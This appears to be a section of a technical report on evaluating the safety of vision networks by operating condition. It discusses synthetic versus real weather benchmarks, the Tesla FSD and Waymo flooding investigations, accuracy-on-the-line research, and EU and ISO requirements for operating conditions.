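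Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how segmentation networks perform under synthetic corruptions and in real weather. They used networks trained on Cityscapes, whose images show streets in typical weather. For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes images at severity level three of five. For the real test, they used ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored both tests by how closely the areas marked by the network overlapped with the correct ones.

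They then calculated the correlation between the networks' synthetic and real scores. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. They did not report how well the rankings agreed, but we can estimate this if we assume that the scores follow bell curves. With a correlation of r, two networks chosen at random keep the same order with a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π:

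| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Estimated chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Someone who chose between two networks by their scores in synthetic fog would pick the worse one for real fog almost four times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow much better, although the two look different to people. Synthetic frost, a picture of frost laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The name and appearance of a corruption are therefore not reliable guides to what it can predict.

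The study lists only 26 combinations of network design and image-processing backbone for Cityscapes, which limits how much we can conclude. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.65 for the fog correlation and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many are variants of the same design, so the real uncertainty is greater. The synthetic and real images also show different streets, which could lower the correlations, although the one for snow was still high.

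Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions can replace real images when researchers compare networks. That conclusion is too strong for fog and darkness. The average may also be high simply because a network that labels clear streets well tends to label snowy ones well too. Taori and colleagues adjusted for performance on clear images but Agnihotri and colleagues did not, so both findings can be true. To justify running the synthetic tests, researchers would need to show that these tests predict real performance better than the clear-weather score alone.

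A high correlation also doesn't mean that the failure rates match. Suppose three networks make errors on 10%, 20% and 30% of synthetic images and on 30%, 40% and 50% of real ones. The correlation is perfect and the ranking is the same, but all three synthetic rates are 20 points too low. The synthetic test would be good enough for choosing a network, but using its error rates in the formula for the failure probability would give a dangerously low figure.

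An assessor can use real images from a few important cells to correct the synthetic results. If a network fails on 12% of synthetic images and 20% of real ones at a visibility of 150 metres, the assessor should use 20% in the calculation. The synthetic curve can then help estimate the failure rate at 120 metres. This assumes that the gap between synthetic and real fog changes little over those 30 metres, which a second set of real images could test.

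### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Incidents on public roads test all the links at once, but they rarely show which link failed, and investigators may not know how often the system handled the same conditions safely. The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has both problems.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related to the nine crashes it had already counted. NHTSA estimated that the upgraded investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first phase.

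Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers about further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its July 2026 request for information, the agency still only alleges that the warning software has a safety defect. Tesla has said that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency has asked for the test results behind this claim.

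Tesla had written software to detect poor visibility, and NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common. If the agency's concerns are justified, Tesla knew about these conditions but handled them badly, and a more accurate estimate of how often fog occurs would not have solved that problem.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an assessment by operating condition requires. It wants to know the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with figures for fog density or visibility where Tesla has them. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver being warned. The letter also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, which could be used to calculate a crash rate per mile with FSD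 engaged, but not a separate rate for fog.

### Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads

Waymo operates driverless cars in several US cities. On 20 April 2026, one entered a flooded road in San Antonio with nobody on board, and the water swept it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) cites a local newspaper for this account. The newspaper also reported that another empty Waymo needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

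NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect for which Waymo recalled its fleet. On higher-speed roads, a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Because this failure came after detection, a test that checked only whether the network had recognised the water would have counted it as a success. An assessment of the perception network therefore has to be combined with tests of what the car does with the network's output.

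Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect. This means that all the cars had the affected software, not that every car would drive into every flood. Because they shared that software, one storm could expose the same weakness in many cars at once, so their failures are not independent.

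Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. NHTSA says every affected car had received this interim update by 20 April, while Waymo was still developing the final remedy. On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta. An empty Waymo became stuck, and the company suspended its service there. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that, according to Waymo, the water rose before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect.

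A passenger's account suggests that warnings were not the only problem. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one of the newspaper's videographers got stuck three times on one journey. She said the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later chose the lane with the deeper water. If she is right, the car may have failed to detect the water or misjudged its depth. Neither fault matches the defect in the recall report. But this is one person's account, and the car's data could show something else.

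Flooding was a known condition by then, and the new restrictions were meant to deal with it. But they used the weather as a proxy for the depth of water on the road ahead. A blocked drain can flood a street in moderate rain, and a burst water main can flood one on a dry day. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a burst main.

It is less clear whether Waymo had thought deep water too rare to matter. Averages over all trips could easily give that impression. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, so ten cars driving into deep water each month would be about one trip in 200,000, even if the cars failed almost every time they reached a flooded lane.

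The problem recurred in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, one car blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before suspending the service, so a lack of warning can't explain these cases, though it might explain the one in Atlanta.

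### When conditions and failure rates change

Schnitzer and colleagues list data drift among the problems that arise after deployment. Drift can change the distribution of operating conditions, the failure rates, or both. The assessor needs to know which has changed, because the remedies differ.

Seasons mainly change how likely each operating condition is. Suppose that in November the foggy site has 48% clear days, 30% clear nights, 6% foggy days and 16% foggy nights. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the failure probability is 4.4% for that month, compared with 2.5% for the year. Using a separate distribution for each month avoids applying the yearly figure to every month. The failure rates within the cells may still change a little, for example because leaves cover the road.

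A new site can change how often the network fails under each condition, as well as how often each condition occurs, because signs, clothing and street lighting differ between places. A company expanding to another city can re-weight its old results to get a first estimate, but it should also collect some images there before relying on that estimate.

An ageing sensor changes the failure rates without changing the weather. For instance, a scratched lens might raise the failure rate on foggy nights from 20% to 30%, which would add 0.8 percentage points to the site's annual failure probability. Distinguishing these two rates with a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about 200 independent images of foggy nights, according to Wiesbrock's formula.

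A software update can change every failure rate at once. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports on an update that Tesla began releasing to selected users in November 2026. Tesla claims that the update upgrades every part of the driving network, handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and is better at avoiding deep standing water. The single factor of 25 doesn't show whether performance improved in fog, in glare or mostly in clear weather.

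After an update like this, the assessor can keep the condition distribution and run the new network on the stored test images. This takes little work and shows in which cells the new version does worse, but it works only if the sensors are the same. When Tesla stopped using radar, test results from cars with radar could not show how well the cameras performed alone.

When assessors revise the probabilities from operating data, they have to decide how much weight to give old observations. Suppose the model is based on 5,000 observations, 8% of them from foggy nights, and a new season adds 1,000 more, 15% of them from foggy nights. Pooling all the observations gives a foggy-night probability of 9.2%. Counting each old observation as half gives 10%, and discarding the old ones gives 15%. The last figure is best if the route has moved permanently into a foggier valley, but too high if the season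 was unusually foggy. Long-term weather records can help the assessor decide between these explanations.

Failure rates are harder to revise because someone has to establish the correct answer for each image. The vehicle can sometimes do this itself for fixed objects. Once it has read a speed sign clearly from 10 metres, it can check what the network reported at 50 metres, but it can't do this for a sign it never detected.

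Safety measures can make the operating data less informative. If vehicles stop whenever fog is thick, the fleet will record few failures in thick fog because it no longer drives there. The operator cannot tell from this low number whether a new version of the network could cope, and has to test it separately in thick fog, on a closed track or with a safety driver on board.

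## What assessment by condition adds to accuracy testing

The case for assessing a network condition by condition, as well as measuring its accuracy, has three premises:

1. The network's failure rate differs between operating conditions.
2. The mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the test set, or nobody knows it well.
3. Some conditions matter more than others because failures there do more harm.

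It concludes that a single accuracy figure can mislead an assessor about how safe a network is and which of several networks to choose.

If the first of the three is true, either of the others is enough to make accuracy a poor guide to safety. A different mix of conditions makes the average wrong, and when harm is unequal, even a correct average doesn't reflect how much harm the errors cause.

Accuracy can point to the wrong network only if each network does better in some conditions. Of the two convolutional speed-sign networks, for example, one did better in thin haze and the other in thick haze. If network A fails less often than network B in every condition, A is the better choice for any mix of conditions and any weighting of harm, and an ordinary test on the same images will show it.

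### How well the premises hold

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* provides recent evidence on the first premise. It trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and tested them on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. The largest loss of detection performance was 62.9%, at night.

Part of that loss may come from the change of dataset, since the study had no clear ACDC images for comparison. This matters less for the premise, which requires only that conditions differ from each other, because all four bad conditions come from ACDC. However, some results for single object types are weak. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so the finding that fog hardly affected bus detection could easily be chance.

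The study also averages the share of clear-weather performance that a detector keeps in each of the four conditions to give a single index. A detector that kept 96% in fog, rain and snow but only 37% at night would score 0.81, which counts as "moderately robust" on the study's scale. The index can therefore hide a failure in one condition, just as overall accuracy can.

The second premise depends on the site. Large driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes, according to the same study, so they are a poor match for a route with long winter nights. But Schnitzer and colleagues point out that fog and heavy rain, which matter for a driverless train, are generally no concern for a vehicle inside a factory. A random sample of images from the factory may reproduce its conditions well enough. An assessor can check whether a test set matches the site by logging conditions there and comparing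 them with the test set's labels. In 2023, Khlaaf observed that most audits of algorithms did not consider the conditions of use, without which this comparison cannot be made.

Khlaaf's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a hazard with its severity, supports the third premise. Suppose half of a vehicle's images come from car parks and half from main roads. Network A fails on 1% of car park images and 3% of main road images. Network B fails on 4% of car park images and 1% of main road images. A has the lower overall failure probability, 2% compared with 2.5%. But if a failure on a main road does ten times as much harm as one in a car park, A causes more than twice as much harm as B. The assessor doesn't need to know the exact ratio of harms, because B is safer whenever the ratio exceeds 1.5.

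### Accuracy on the line

Experiments with large numbers of models raise a serious objection to the conclusion about choosing a network. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested them on images both similar to and different from their training data.

They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. For many pairs of test sets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

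| Change from the original test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic fog on small photographs | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Synthetic brightening of small photographs | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, other models | 63 | 0.536 |

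On several of these test sets, the line stayed the same when model size, the amount of training data or the length of training changed. If one candidate recognises 95% of clear images and another 80%, the first will almost certainly do better in this kind of fog too. Developers can therefore discard weak candidates without testing them in every condition.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. R² fell to 0.44 when they added random noise to each pixel independently, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied across the image in the same way as the photographs. Models with 95% accuracy on the original test set scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing between the two possible answers) to 95% on tissue samples from a hospital missing from the training data.

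Later studies found lines that slope downwards. This can happen when a network relies on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps on data like the training set but misleads elsewhere. For example, a network might learn to find cars by the shadows beneath them. The more it relied on shadows, the better it would do in sunshine and the worse in fog.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the tissue samples more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks, each from ten random starting points, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They also found downward trends, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

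According to Teney and colleagues, earlier researchers missed these downward trends because their models were too similar. When Teney's team kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trends disappeared. Where such a trend exists, selecting a model by its accuracy on familiar data may mean discarding the one that would have worked best on other data.

Errors in the data can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. They proved this for a simple linear classifier and demonstrated it on real datasets.

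Even when models with higher accuracy on the original data are also more accurate on new data overall, the relationship can be reversed for a group of images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches a test set for such a group. For one wildlife camera, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.89 over all images but −0.77 over a selection of up to 1,000. The selection included infrared images and partly hidden animals but left out animals in the middle of a daylight picture. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

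A program that searches for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selected images on models that were not used in the search. Random selections of images still showed the strong positive correlation. In a set of drawings and photographs, the group that the program found contained only about 6% of the images, so the size of the problem varies between datasets.

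The choice between two networks can depend on how often a condition occurs. For example, hypothetical network A recognises 95% of daylight images and 40% of infrared ones, while network B recognises 90% of daylight images and 60% of infrared ones. If one image in ten is infrared, A has the higher overall accuracy, at 89.5% compared with 87% for B. If more than a fifth of the images at a site are infrared, B is more accurate overall.

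*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that the choice of test sets often explains why models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate under new conditions. It derives the conditions under which a test set reveals whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and finds that most leading test sets probably don't meet them. If so, the trend is weak evidence that a more accurate model will also do better at a site where a spurious correlation misleads it.

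These studies mostly concern animals, medical images and small photographs, so they don't establish how strong the correlation is for pedestrians in real fog. They do support using ordinary accuracy to shortlist networks, then testing those networks by condition.

### Why a line does not give one network's failure probability

Even if the models lie perfectly on a line, its slope depends on the new conditions. In a simplified mathematical model, Miller and colleagues show that

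probit of new accuracy ≈ (α / γ) × probit of original accuracy

where α measures how much of the difference between the classes survives the change of conditions, and γ how much the noise grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a network with 99% accuracy drops to 94.8%. With α/γ = 0.5, it drops to 87.8%. The order of the models is the same in both cases, but the error rate rises from 1% to about 5% in one and 12% in the other.

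Finding the slope requires testing several networks on labelled images from the new conditions, and anyone who has those images can test the chosen network on them directly.

The scatter around the line also matters at low error rates. Suppose the models' accuracies in fog have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale, and the line has an R² of 0.99. The remaining scatter then has a standard deviation of 0.06. If the line predicts an error rate of 1% for a network, the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.4%, allowing two standard deviations either side.

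The same scatter is a bigger problem when the candidates are similar, as they usually are when developers choose a network for a vehicle from several good ones. If the candidates' original accuracies are spread only a tenth as widely as those of all the models, R² drops from 0.99 to about 0.5. Assuming normal distributions, the one of two candidates with the higher original accuracy then does better in fog only about three times in four.

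### Whether a larger test set would be enough

Developers could also argue that a large, representative test set is enough. If they draw enough images at random from actual operation, the ordinary error rate estimates the failure probability directly, without a list of conditions or a condition distribution. Such a sample also includes conditions that nobody thought to list, such as smoke or a dirty lens, which a model made of cells leaves out. If such a sample exists, an assessor should use it to check the prediction from the cells.

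Testing a rare condition with a random sample requires a lot of labelling. If one image in 10,000 shows dense fog at night, developers need to label about a million random images to obtain 100 that do. They can label far fewer if they use weather records to find foggy nights.

A sample that represents one site may not represent the next. If the developers kept only the total number of errors, they cannot adjust it to the new site's mix of conditions. The testers of the cat-and-dog classifier could make this kind of adjustment with separate results for cats and dogs. Sorting the old images by condition would make the results reusable, but doing so is already a form of assessment by condition.

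The average over a representative sample can also hide poor performance on one group. The railway detector in Wiesbrock's example may miss no more than one person in 100 million. With equal numbers of people with light and dark skin, it roughly meets that limit overall, even though it misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows.

The smaller the group, the less its miss rate affects the average. If one person in ten had dark skin, the average would be about 0.21 in 100 million, almost five times better than required, while the miss rate for that group would stay the same. A larger representative sample would only make the estimate of this average more precise.

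Wiesbrock adds skin colour to the model as a variable to test each group separately. The other conditions then need their own probabilities within each group. For example, if one group crosses the track at night more often, its test images should include more night scenes. This takes a lot of testing, because each group needs about 300 million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit.

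### What an assessor gains

Failure rates by condition help an operator decide where a system may run. If the network is good enough at visibilities above 250 metres but not below, the operator can restrict it to the clearer conditions. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes operators who start with such restrictions and relax them as evidence accumulates. Failure rates by condition also show whether it is worth using different networks in different conditions.

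They also provide targets for data collection. A standard statistical rule is to allocate labels in proportion to pᵢ × √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability of a cell and rᵢ its failure rate. Under this rule, foggy nights should make up about 2,770 of 10,000 test images at the site where fog gathers at night, compared with 100 in the original test set. The standard error of the overall failure probability would fall from 0.33 to 0.12 percentage points without any additional labels.

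Wiesbrock suggests comparing each cell's share of the training images with the cell's probability. A cell that is common at the site but almost absent from the training set is an obvious one to collect more images for.

Assessment by condition also produces evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a defined environment. An accuracy figure that doesn't specify the environment can contribute little to it. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top, and split that claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test, proof or analysis.

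Engineers might narrow the claim "the train detects obstacles safely" to "the train detects a person at 200 metres in fog with a visibility of at least 400 metres". They need claims this specific because, as Schnitzer and colleagues note, measuring a system's overall robustness is generally impractical.

Dong and colleagues provide templates for the part of the tree that concerns failure probability. This argument depends on how rigorously the assessor carried out each step, from dividing the inputs into cells to combining the results. A reviewer can then challenge the estimated frequency of fog, for instance, without rejecting the measured failure rates.

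### What the approach costs

Every cell needs its own labelled images. If 250 images per cell are enough, the 60 cells that O'Brien and colleagues used for pedestrians require 15,000 images, and the 1,350 cells for automated parking require 337,500. These numbers assume failure rates around 20% and a tolerance of five percentage points. Measuring rare failures takes far more images. Schnitzer and colleagues consider the number of tests needed for a cautious statistical estimate impractically high.

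Wiesbrock recommends simulation to reduce the labelling work, since the contents of simulated images are already known. But engineers then have to build the scenes and check them against real images.

Some researchers try to predict a network's performance on unlabelled new images, for example from how often several networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods. On seven categories of pictures in different artistic styles, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79 for five methods. Current methods failed on datasets whose groups involve strong spurious correlations, which is where an assessor would most need to find a hidden group.

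The calculation can also produce figures that look more certain than they are. Zhao and colleagues warn of this when a network has rarely or never failed in testing. Suppose a network passes 1,000 independent tests. If we assumed beforehand that every failure probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the expected failure probability is 0.10%. The same results give 0.05% under the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, so an untested assumption can halve the estimate.

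Zhao and colleagues avoid this by reasoning from the worst case, but they still consider a change in the distribution of conditions a major challenge for any argument based on past operation. A conservative calculation can be too optimistic if it is based on a different site from the one where the system will operate.

### What laws and standards ask about operating conditions

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must also declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article sets no failure rate and lists no operating conditions.

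Two other articles come closer to assessment by condition. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness. Under Article 10, data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A provider who reports one accuracy figure without mentioning fog therefore might not comply with Article 13 if fog is foreseeable and impairs the system.

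The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Under the Act, the European Commission must instead take the article's requirements into account when it makes rules under the separate laws for those vehicles.

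Under ISO 21448, developers of road vehicles must identify *triggering conditions*, such as glare or heavy rain, that can turn a weakness of the system into a hazard. They must test the hazardous scenarios they know and search for ones they don't. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so developers must set and justify their own.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers the definition of the inputs the AI has to handle, the training and test data, the safety argument and monitoring in use. An assessment by condition can supply evidence for each, but neither document prescribes the methods researchers have proposed for calculating a failure probability.

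European aviation guidance deals most directly with the condition distribution. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the ODD of a machine-learning component by the ranges and distributions of its operating parameters. The data have to be complete and representative for that ODD. EASA also asks for monitoring in operation, so that users receive an indication when the inputs no longer fit the ranges or distributions for which the applicant showed that the component works.
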